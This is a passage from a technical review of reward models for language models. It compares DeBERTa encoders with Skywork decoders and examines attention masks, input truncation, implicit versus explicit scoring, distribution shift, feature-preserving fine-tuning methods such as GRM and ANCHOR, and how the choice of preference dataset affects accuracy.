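A simpler way to isolate the effect of attention direction is to fine-tune the same pretrained decoder twice, once with the causal mask and once without it. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma 2 in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*. They tested the results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI. Removing the mask raised the average GLUE score from 88.6 to 89.4 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.4 to 90.9 for the 9-billion-parameter one.

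Pooling had a larger effect. With the mask on, the 2B model scored 88.6 when it used the last token's vector and 84.5 when it averaged all the tokens' vectors. Early tokens in a causal model attend to little of the text, so including their vectors makes the average a poorer summary. Without the mask, all five pooling methods scored within 0.7 points of each other. Suganthan and colleagues report the best of these five for the unmasked models and the best of three for the masked ones, and having more methods to choose from could account for part of a half-point lead.

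*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) reports the opposite result for Qwen3 0.6B, the base model of Skywork's smallest reward model. Here the model chooses among several options by comparing a vector for the question with a vector for each option. Switching to bidirectional attention lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.0 points on familiar kinds of tasks and by 5.4 to 11.8 points on held-out ones. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, accuracy fell by 13.9 to 25.1 points.

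The amount of retraining probably explains much of the disagreement. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* used LoRA, which, like TinyRM's related DoRA method, keeps the original weights fixed. The paper suggests that the network struggled to adjust to the new attention pattern, but it did not test whether longer or more extensive training would help. *Learn Before Represent* (2026) also got better results with causal attention when turning a decoder into a model for comparing texts, and it offers a similar explanation.

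Bidirectional attention can help when the model is retrained more. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) converts Gemma decoders into models with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, then continues pretraining. Keeping the encoder causal instead of making it bidirectional lowered the average benchmark score by 4.1 points after pretraining and by 4.7 after instruction tuning.

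DeBERTa had bidirectional attention from the start, so it never had to adjust to a change in attention direction. Bidirectional attention also doesn't prevent a model from acquiring broad knowledge. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with fully bidirectional attention on 12 trillion tokens, and it is competitive with Qwen2.5 7B on several benchmarks. Gaps in DeBERTa's knowledge are more likely due to its pretraining collection, which was about 300 times smaller.

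Causal attention lowers accuracy when text comes before the context needed to interpret it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 decoders on multiple-choice questions about a passage. With the passage first, they averaged 69.3%. Blocking the answer options from attending to the passage reduced accuracy to 42.5%. The causal mask does the same blocking when the options come before the passage. In that order, repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points. Reward models avoid most of this loss because the prompt comes before the answer.

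### Cutting off long answers

A DeBERTa reward model with a 512-token limit may not process the end of a long answer, so it could miss a wrong conclusion or a violated instruction there. Liu and colleagues chose a much higher limit for Skywork's models to avoid cutting off answers.

When EvalForge raised its own model's input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens, accuracy on 1,988 held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 70.26% to 70.46%, a net gain of four pairs. In 776 of the pairs (39%), the prompt plus at least one of the two answers exceeds 512 tokens. Even if the whole net gain came from these longer pairs, accuracy on them rose by only about half a percentage point. More than four verdicts may have changed, since verdicts that became wrong would offset others that became right.

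This test shows that giving an already trained model more text barely helps, but not what the model would have learned from training on longer texts. EvalForge trained it on inputs of up to 512 tokens, so it was never trained to use text beyond that point. DeBERTa represents the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions, so it can process longer inputs without an error, but this doesn't train it to use the extra text. EvalForge tried training at 1,024 tokens, but the run crashed after eight and a half hours, before it had saved a checkpoint.

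The pairs also came from the same source as the training data. In a math benchmark, the part that separates a right answer from a wrong one may come at the end, so cutting it off could matter much more. Scoring the RewardBench 2 answers that fit within 512 tokens separately from the longer ones would test this without new training.

### Two ways to get a score from the same decoder

DeBERTa and Skywork's models both compute their scores by applying a linear layer to one vector. A decoder can also produce a score without a new layer, from the probabilities it gives to the words of an answer. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods using the same base model, training pairs and Bradley–Terry loss.

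They call the usual kind an explicit reward model. Its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $u \cdot h_{x,y}$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the vector the decoder computes for the whole text and $u$ is the list of learned weights. An implicit reward model uses

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probability for the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO trains a language model by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to exactly this quantity, so every model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* had already found that such models generalize less well than explicit ones.

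Razin and colleagues trace the difference to what a single training step changes. Suppose that training updates only the last layer and leaves the vectors alone. For an explicit model, a step on one preference pair changes the margin between two new answers $a$ and $b$ by

$$\eta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,(h_a - h_b)\cdot(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is the current margin on the training pair. The margin moves in favour of $a$ if $a$ differs from $b$ in the same direction as the chosen answer differs from the rejected one. The vectors from pretraining reflect meaning, so a model that has learned to prefer "yes" to "no" can also prefer "certainly" to "nope", even if neither word appeared in training.

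For an implicit model with one-word answers, the margin between $a$ and $b$ is

$$\beta\,(U_a - U_b)\cdot h_x - \beta\,(U_a^{0} - U_b^{0})\cdot h_x,$$

where $U_a$ is the word-prediction layer's list of weights for word $a$, and the superscript 0 marks the weights before training. A step on "yes" over "no" changes the margin only through the weights for those two words. The weights for "certainly" and "nope" stay as they were, so the margin between them remains zero however long training lasts. The model is left with a tie, which counts as 50% accuracy.

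Results can be worse with longer answers, because training can lower the scores of answers that mean the same as the chosen ones and raise the scores of answers that mean the same as the rejected ones. Words that fit the same place in a sentence share a limited amount of probability, so making "yes" more likely after "the answer is" makes "certainly" less likely there, and making "no" less likely elsewhere makes "nope" more likely.

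The effect was most extreme in a small experiment by Razin and colleagues. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, wrote a few short answers by hand, and always marked the agreeing answer as chosen. Both kinds of model learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models got about 2% right.

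The main experiment used six instruction-tuned decoders with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each was trained both ways on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds. The table shows average pairwise accuracy on 200 examples per test.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same pairs, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| The same pairs, answers in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
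| The same pairs, answers in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench, math | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH, another math test | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models score higher on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but the drops in accuracy fit less well with the explanation that implicit models rely more on particular words. Rewording lowers the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points. Translation replaces nearly every word, so it should most affect a model that relies on particular words, yet it lowers the explicit models' accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit models' by only about 3. The implicit models started closer to chance and had less to lose, but they also kept a larger share of their lead over chance (about 78%, against 61% for the explicit models).

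Neither scoring method is better for every kind of distribution shift. When the subject changed to math and code, the implicit models averaged 72.0% accuracy and the explicit ones 62.1%. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. In a second experiment, they trained the same decoders on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. Both kinds of model then scored about 97% on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench's math subset the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. On UltraFeedback, both scored slightly below chance.

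*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* suggests instead that implicit models are weaker because they must learn to write good answers, which is harder than telling good answers from bad. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model has to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route can be much harder than checking one. Their implicit model identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never produced a valid route itself. They also proved that an implicit model can in principle judge answers correctly without becoming much more likely to write correct ones.

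Scores read from word probabilities are a problem when they depend on the probability of the answer's own words. Razin and colleagues also trained models to say whether an answer is correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. These models got 71.4% on UltraFeedback and averaged 66.6% on its reworded and translated versions, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones. TinyRM's fill-in-the-blank format also avoids the problem, because the word it predicts is always one of two digits.

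The scoring method can't explain the 29-point gap on RewardBench 2 between OpenAssistant's DeBERTa encoder and Skywork's smallest decoder, because DeBERTa and Skywork's models are all explicit. But the analysis suggests how pretraining could contribute. An explicit model can generalize its preferences to new answers only if the base model's vectors for similar kinds of good answers point in similar directions, and DeBERTa was pretrained on far less text than Qwen3.

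We can also roughly compare the decoders in this experiment with EvalForge's encoder. Razin and colleagues removed every example with a prompt or answer longer than 512 tokens, so their decoders did not benefit from very long inputs. The explicit decoders averaged 75.2% after training on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while EvalForge's DeBERTa reached 70.3% after training on 60,700. The decoders' lead is uncertain because the test sets differ and the decoders' figure, based on 200 test examples, has a standard error of about three points. But they at least came close to the encoder's accuracy with a thirtieth of the data. On RewardBench's math subset, however, they averaged 51.3%, which is about chance, so decoders with up to 8 billion parameters can fail on unfamiliar data after training on a small, narrow set of preferences.

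## The evidence that distribution shift causes the drop

In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, rewording the answers in UltraFeedback's held-out pairs lowered the explicit decoders' accuracy by 6.5 points, even though the models, prompts and labels stayed the same. Distribution shift can therefore lower a reward model's accuracy. It is less clear how much of the small encoders' drop in accuracy the shift explains, and whether it explains why decoders' accuracy drops less.

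### What the shift explanation predicts

If shift is the main cause, each reward model should do best on data like its own. Testing this takes some care, because some test sets are harder than others and some reward models are better than others at everything. Both problems go away if two models, each trained on a different dataset, take both datasets' tests. Write $a_{S,T}$ for the accuracy of a model trained on dataset $S$ and tested on dataset $T$. The home advantage for datasets A and B is then

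$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{A,A} - a_{B,A}) + (a_{B,B} - a_{A,B})\right].$$

If the model trained on A is 5 points better everywhere, that adds 5 to the first bracket and subtracts 5 from the second. If A's test is harder for both models equally, the difference in the first bracket doesn't change. $H$ therefore measures only the benefit of familiar data. If distribution shift causes the drop, $H$ should be positive, and if it is large compared with the models' difference in general quality, the two models should also swap ranks when the test changes.

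Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on the harm that a change in inputs can do. Let $e$ be the error in a reward model's score for an answer. They rewrite the average error on test data as a weighted average over the training data and apply a standard inequality, which gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[e]\right| \le C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{test}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

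The ratio inside $C$ measures how much more common an example is in the test data than in the training data. If the two distributions match, $C$ is 1. If one kind of prompt makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data, and nothing else differs, $C$ is 1.67. If its share of the training data is 1% instead, $C$ is about 5, and if it never appears in training, $C$ is unbounded. Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers, so two moderate shifts can combine into a large one.

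This result assumes that the same reward is correct in training and testing, so it doesn't cover changes in the labelling rule. It also limits the average error in the scores, not pairwise accuracy. The base model affects the limit only through its error on the training data, so an encoder and a decoder with equal training error get the same limit, even if the decoder's pretraining makes it much better at handling unfamiliar text. The result therefore gives no reason to expect encoders to lose more accuracy than decoders under this form of shift.

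### The two DeBERTa models

EvalForge trained its DeBERTa reward model on data from UltraFeedback. The model beats OpenAssistant's larger DeBERTa by 10.2 points on UltraFeedback but trails it by 6.7 on RewardBench 2. EvalForge attributes this reversal to distribution shift, saying each model does well on the data it was trained on.

The UltraFeedback result supports this. If only capacity mattered, the model with 2.4 times as many parameters should have scored higher there too. The RewardBench 2 result is less informative because that benchmark is outside both models' training distributions. If shift causes the drop, both should do poorly on it, but either could do better than the other. OpenAssistant's model could lead because it is larger, because it trained on four sources of preferences instead of one, or because those sources are slightly closer to the benchmark. Shift and capacity are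 both consistent with the reversal, and both could contribute to it.

We know only the first bracket in the formula. Measuring the second would require testing EvalForge's model on held-out data from OpenAssistant's mixture, such as the summary comparisons or WebGPT. The data is public, but EvalForge reports no such test. If the smaller model also scored higher there, its lead on UltraFeedback would seem to reflect general quality more than familiarity with the data.

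Distribution shift alone also doesn't explain the gap between encoders and decoders. Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 were as new to Skywork's reward models as to the DeBERTa models, yet Skywork's smallest decoder scores 29 points higher than OpenAssistant's encoder. The decoder may face a smaller shift because its 26 million training pairs include more examples like the benchmark's, in which case the preference data is the cause. Or it may lose less accuracy from the same amount of shift, which would point to the base model or the architecture.

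### Four training sets with the same frozen features

A cleaner test keeps the base model fixed and changes only the preference data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ran every answer through a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then trained a linear layer on the resulting vectors, using the Bradley–Terry loss and 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets. They always tested on UltraFeedback, relabeled by Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B reward model. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

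| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 74.0 | 3.30 | 10.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 74.8 | 0.85 | 10.5 |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 78.4 | 15.14 | 8.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2 | 8.96 | 11.3 |

As the shift explanation predicts, training on UltraFeedback works best. Base model, loss, scoring method and number of pairs were the same in every row, so the spread of 8.2 points must come from the preference data. However, the spread could reflect the quality of the data as well as its similarity to the test, and one test set isn't enough to calculate how much a model gains from training on similar data. The new labels probably reduce UltraFeedback's lead, since none of the four models trained on labels from Skywork's model.

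Pairwise accuracies of 82.2% and 74.0% correspond to about 64% and 52% on a best-of-4 test, under the conversion used earlier. That 12-point difference is much smaller than the 29-point difference between OpenAssistant's encoder and Skywork's smallest decoder. However, full fine-tuning could produce a larger difference, because a linear layer on fixed features can specialize only so much in its training data.

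Pukdee and colleagues use two quantities to explain such differences. The first is the margin $\Delta_{r^*}$ in the target score $r^*$, the score that training is supposed to recover. A learned score $\hat r$ orders a pair correctly whenever the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin. If A should beat B by 3, an error of 2 cannot reverse the order, but if A should win by only 1, the same error can.

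The second quantity, connectivity, measures how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that matter on the test. In the version for real datasets, it is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the model could learn, and $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ are their margins. The numerator is how much they disagree on training pairs and the denominator is how much they disagree on test pairs. The infimum picks out the worst case, two functions that training can barely tell apart but that give very different results on the test.

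Suppose a linear model has two features, politeness and correctness, which vary independently. In the test pairs, the average squared difference between the two answers is 1 for each feature. In the training pairs, it is 4 for politeness and 0.04 for correctness, because nearly all the answers were equally correct. The training-to-test ratios are therefore 4 and 0.04, and the connectivity is the smaller one. Training would teach this model a lot about the value of politeness but almost nothing about the value of correctness.

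To get from these quantities to accuracy, pick any threshold $k$. A pair is safe if its true margin is at least $k$ and the error in the learned margin is below $k$. Accuracy is therefore at least the share of pairs with large enough margins minus the share with errors that are too large. The second share is at most the mean squared error divided by $k^2$, and low connectivity raises the limit on that error. The result is

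$$\text{accuracy} \ge \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\lambda}\right],$$

where $D$ is a constant and Comp shrinks with more training pairs and grows with the flexibility of the model. If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the mean squared error is at most 0.2, accuracy is at least 70%. Halving the connectivity would double the limit on the error to 0.4 and lower the guarantee to 50%.

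The guarantee can be much lower than the actual accuracy. In small synthetic experiments, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Connectivity predicts accuracy even less well on the real datasets. SHP has the highest connectivity, yet UltraFeedback scores 3.8 points higher. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet it scores 0.8 points higher, a difference within the noise.

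Pukdee and colleagues argue that UltraFeedback outperforms SHP because its margins are larger. With four datasets and two explanatory quantities, such an explanation is easy to find after the fact. The table also reports margins of the learned scores, whereas the theorem uses margins of the target score, which should be the same in every row if all four datasets shared a target.

They probably don't share one, and connectivity can't detect this, because it depends only on which answers people compared, not on which they chose. Flipping every label in a training set would leave its connectivity unchanged but push the model's accuracy below chance. Connectivity is also hard to estimate. In theory, it is exactly 1 when the training and test comparisons come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test set came out at about 0.0009. The vectors have 4,096 dimensions,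 and 10,000 pairs are probably too few to find the worst-covered direction reliably.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the others

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the test on both sides that the DeBERTa comparison lacks. They mainly study training on labels from a weaker model, but as a reference they also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the original labels of six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They tested each reward model on the test sets of all three datasets in its group. Each cell gives pairwise accuracy for Llama and then Qwen.

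| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
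| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

Within each column, which compares models on the same test, the model trained on that test's dataset does best on five of the six tests, in both the Llama and Qwen families. Comparing one model's scores across a row can mislead because some tests are harder or noisier than others. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18.4 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3, but even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets only 72.6% there. So 6.7 of the 18.4 points reflect a harder or noisier test, and the other 11.7 reflect training on different data.

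The exception is PKU-SafeRLHF, where the model trained on the dataset comes last on its own test. That model also comes last on the other two harmlessness tests, so PKU-SafeRLHF seems to be poor training data under this recipe. Among the Llama models, it trails the RAIL model by 7.2 points on the PKU test and by 9.9 points on RAIL's test. The home advantage for this pair is therefore 1.3 points, in the direction expected under distribution shift. Noisy labels may partly explain the PKU model's poor performance, because a Llama model trained on PKU pairs labeled by a 1-billion-parameter model scored 90.8% on the PKU test, compared with 89.3% for one trained on the original labels.

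The home advantage is positive for every pair of datasets within a group, in both model families (12 values, six per family). It averages 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness, and the largest value is 13.4, for HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful with Qwen. Some of the harmlessness values are small enough to be sampling error. Le and colleagues report the overall average, 5.2 points, as the gap that remains when a model has correct labels but from the wrong dataset.

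The variation between random seeds that Le and colleagues report is not much help in judging these differences. About 40% of the standard deviations in their full accuracy table are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, and none is larger than 0.77, which is unlikely in real training runs. Each test's sampling error, roughly one point, is a safer guide.

A large modern decoder can also do badly on data outside its training distribution. The two models trained on HelpSteer3 score 61.0% and 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, about the same as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa on UltraFeedback (60.1%). The tests differ in difficulty, so similar scores don't mean the models are equally good. But if only DeBERTa had been tested outside its training distribution, it would have been easy to blame its architecture for the low score.

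The tables can't show which part of the shift causes the drop, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its chosen answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, Anthropic's labellers only picked the better answer, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Changing the dataset therefore changes both the inputs and the labelling method. The amount of training data also varies, from about 8,000 pairs (RAIL) to 115,000 (Anthropic Helpful).

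### Whether fine-tuning damages general features

The studies so far show that accuracy falls on unfamiliar data, but not what happens inside the model. One theory is that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset damages the broadly useful features the model learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) argued this for fine-tuning in general. A new scoring layer starts with random weights, so early training changes the features in more or less arbitrary directions. The features and the layer then adapt to each other on the training data, but features for unfamiliar inputs don't adapt in the same way and may no longer match the layer.

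The paper proves that when the pretrained features are good, fine-tuning the whole network can do worse on unfamiliar inputs than training only the final layer. It proposes training that layer first, with everything else frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network, which improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, applied the idea to reward models. Their method, GRM, keeps the decoder's word-prediction layer alongside the new scoring layer. Both layers use the same hidden states (the vectors inside the network), and the training loss is

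$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. In the version that worked best, the second term trains the model to give the chosen answer a high probability, so the hidden states have to remain useful for generating text. The default $\alpha$ is only 0.01, and both 0 and 0.1 did worse on unfamiliar data.

The table compares three reward models built on Gemma 2B: GRM, a model with ordinary fine-tuning, and a frozen network in which only the scoring layers are trained. All three were trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested on held-out pairs and on two datasets from other sources. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench consists of human judgments of chatbot answers.

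| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
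| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM clearly improves accuracy, and it helps more on HHH-Alignment than on in-distribution data. But if fine-tuning seriously damaged general features, the frozen network should be more accurate than the fine-tuned one on out-of-distribution data. It is in only one of six comparisons, on HHH-Alignment after training on 8,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues cite this result as evidence of damage, but HHH-Alignment has only about 220 test pairs, so the 3.7-point difference is not much larger than the standard error of around three points. On MT-Bench, after the same training, the two networks are about equally accurate. With more training data, the fine-tuned network is more accurate on both out-of-distribution sets. Yang and colleagues note that any harm from distorted features fades as the dataset grows.

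Other results in the paper suggest that GRM does more than protect pretrained features. Averaging three ordinary reward models, which does nothing to preserve those features, raised HHH-Alignment from 73.4 to 76.8 with 400,000 pairs and gave the highest MT-Bench score of any method (73.7). Yang and colleagues also computed the text loss on pretraining documents instead of chosen answers. This worked as well as GRM with 400,000 pairs but less well with 40,000. If GRM helped mainly by preserving what the model learned in pretraining, pretraining text should have worked at least as well, so the chosen answers may provide useful training of their own.

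The largest gain is on RewardBench. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, a version of GRM with a single linear scoring layer raised the average from 68.2 to 78.3, mostly because Reasoning rose from 57.9 to 82.5. In the same setup, label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident predictions, raised Reasoning to 79.7, while a method that requires larger margins for pairs with clearer preferences lowered it to 43.6. Small changes to the loss can move this score a lot, so a high score for one method is weak evidence of why it works.

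### Anchoring the hidden states

ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' method, restricts the features more directly. They use it in weak-to-strong training, where a small reward model (the teacher) learns from human or AI labels and then labels new pairs for a larger one (the student). They ask whether the student can become better than the teacher. The teachers have 1 billion (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen) parameters, and the students have 8 billion.

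During training, ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the original large model and penalizes the student for moving away from it. For each pair, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \mu\,[D(x,y_a) + D(x,y_b)], \qquad D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t\in y}\lVert h_t - h_t^{0}\rVert^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the student's final-layer vector for token $t$ of the answer, $h_t^0$ is the frozen copy's vector for the same token, $d$ is the vector's length and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. GRM lets the hidden states change as long as they still support writing, whereas ANCHOR penalizes any change. The frozen copy is needed only in training, so scoring costs nothing extra.

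Compared with ordinary training on the same weak labels, ANCHOR improved accuracy in 17 of the 24 out-of-distribution tests, and the average gain across all 24 was 0.9 points. The largest gain came when the Llama model was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. This case accounts for almost a third of the total improvement. Le and colleagues ran most of their follow-up experiments in the same setting, so those experiments may make anchoring look more effective than it usually is.

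With Qwen, the same training set and test gave the opposite result. Accuracy fell from 59.4%, which matched the small teacher, to 56.8%. Making the penalty 100 times stronger lowered it further, to 54.3%, and anchoring middle layers instead of the last one gave 55.4%. Le and colleagues conclude that preserving features can't fix every mismatch between datasets. The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels got only 58.4% on this test, so the weak labels weren't the main problem.

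Le and colleagues split the remaining loss on foreign data into two parts. On average, ordinary weak-to-strong training falls 6.4 points short of a model trained on the test dataset's own labels. Of this, 5.2 points is the average home advantage from the tables above, and 1.2 comes from using weak labels. ANCHOR reduces the loss from weak labels to 0.2 points. Their results don't show whether it also reduces the home advantage, because they report no anchored models trained on original labels. ANCHOR also raised accuracy on familiar data by an average of 1.1 points, slightly more than on foreign data, so it may work mainly by stopping the student from copying its teacher's mistakes.

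Several simpler restraints on training also helped in the Llama and HelpSteer3 setting. Stopping early raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by 2.3 points over ordinary training, and shrinking the finished weight changes by a quarter raised it by 2.7, compared with 6.7 for ANCHOR. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the hidden states beat ANCHOR by 1.1 points on UltraFeedback but trailed it by 4.0 on Anthropic Helpful. Shrinking the weight changes did not help Qwen on the same data, or Llama on RAIL. These two failures are weak evidence against the damage theory, because the scoring layer had learned to work with the full changes.

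To look for the lost information directly, Le and colleagues then froze the finished reward models, trained a new linear layer on each one's hidden states with HelpSteer3's original labels, and tested it on all three helpfulness datasets. On Anthropic Helpful, the layer scored 60.0% with ANCHOR's hidden states and 55.1% with those from ordinary training, so ANCHOR's hidden states contain more usable information about preferences. But Le and colleagues don't report this result for the original model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether ordinary training destroyed information the model already had or ANCHOR helped it learn something new.

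The gains from GRM and ANCHOR show that ordinary fine-tuning often generalizes less well than it could, but they are weak evidence that it damages general features. Accuracy can drop on data outside the training distribution without such damage, simply because a layer learns the wrong weights for good features. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiment, the features were frozen, yet the layer trained on HH-RLHF scored 8.2 points below the one trained on UltraFeedback.

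None of these experiments includes an encoder, and fine-tuning might damage small encoders more, or they might have fewer useful features to lose. EvalForge's setup would make a good test because the model is small and the data is public. One could train a scoring layer on frozen DeBERTa with the same 60,700 pairs and compare its RewardBench 2 score with the fine-tuned model's 25.3. A clearly higher score would suggest that fine-tuning had made the features less useful outside UltraFeedback, while a lower one would suggest that DeBERTa's features were not good enough to begin with. ANCHOR would work on an encoder without modification, and DeBERTa's original pretraining task could replace GRM's text loss.

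## How the choice, quality and amount of preference data change the result

The choice of preference data alone can change a reward model's score substantially. Liu and colleagues, who developed Skywork-Reward-V2, trained the same decoder separately on each of 39 public preference datasets, using the same method each time. Scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 31.3 to 66.7. That range is wider than the 29-point gap on the same benchmark between OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, an encoder, and Skywork's smallest decoder, so a difference in data could in principle explain the whole gap.

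### What the main datasets contain

| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Who chose | Pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers' chats with a model | Anthropic's models | The crowdworkers | 161,000 |
| SHP (Stanford) | Questions on Reddit | Reddit users | Reddit votes | 385,000 |
| Learning to Summarize (OpenAI) | Reddit posts | OpenAI's models and people | Hired labellers | 93,000 |
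| UltraFeedback | Public instruction datasets | A pool of language models | GPT-4's ratings | 61,000 in EvalForge's version |
| HelpSteer2 (Nvidia) | Mostly real chatbot requests | Language models | Hired people, rating five attributes | 10,000 |
| HelpSteer3 (Nvidia) | Chat, code, science, several languages | Language models | Several people per pair | 40,000 |
| Skywork's first mixture | Existing public datasets | Mostly language models | People and language models | 80,000 |
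| Tulu 3 8B mixture | Many sources | A wide pool of language models | GPT-4o | 270,000 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | More than 40 public datasets | Mostly language models | Existing labels, rechecked | 26 million |

The older human datasets are noisy because labellers disagree with each other. Lambert and colleagues therefore put the highest achievable accuracy on the HH-RLHF and Learning to Summarize test sets at 60% to 70%. This limit is approximate, since several models in their tables average about 75% on a group of older test sets that includes these two. The training pairs contain the same disagreement, so a model trained on them learns from many labels that another person would have reversed.

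Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built Skywork's first mixture by selecting and filtering existing data, and described it as much smaller than earlier collections. PromptLayer, a software company that catalogues models, lists the mixture's sources as HelpSteer2, WildGuard (safety data), OffsetBias (pairs designed to counter common biases in judges) and Magpie (prompts and answers generated by language models).

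### Missing kinds of data

UltraRM is a 13-billion-parameter reward model from the makers of UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, it picks the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests and 21% of offensive ones, but picks the helpful answer for 94.8% of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Lambert and colleagues describe it as focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Its training mixture had no dedicated safety set, although they list HH-RLHF, which partly concerns harmlessness, among its sources. PairRM, which was trained on several of the same datasets, picks refusals even less often.

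Two versions of Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, can be compared more closely because they differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback. The alpha version scores 74.3 on RewardBench's Safety section and 91.6 on Chat, while beta scores 61.0 and 95.3. Lambert and colleagues attribute the 13-point gap in Safety, which is more than five times its standard error, to the removal of refusals from the data. Both versions are DPO models, so the size of the effect might differ in a decoder-based classifier.

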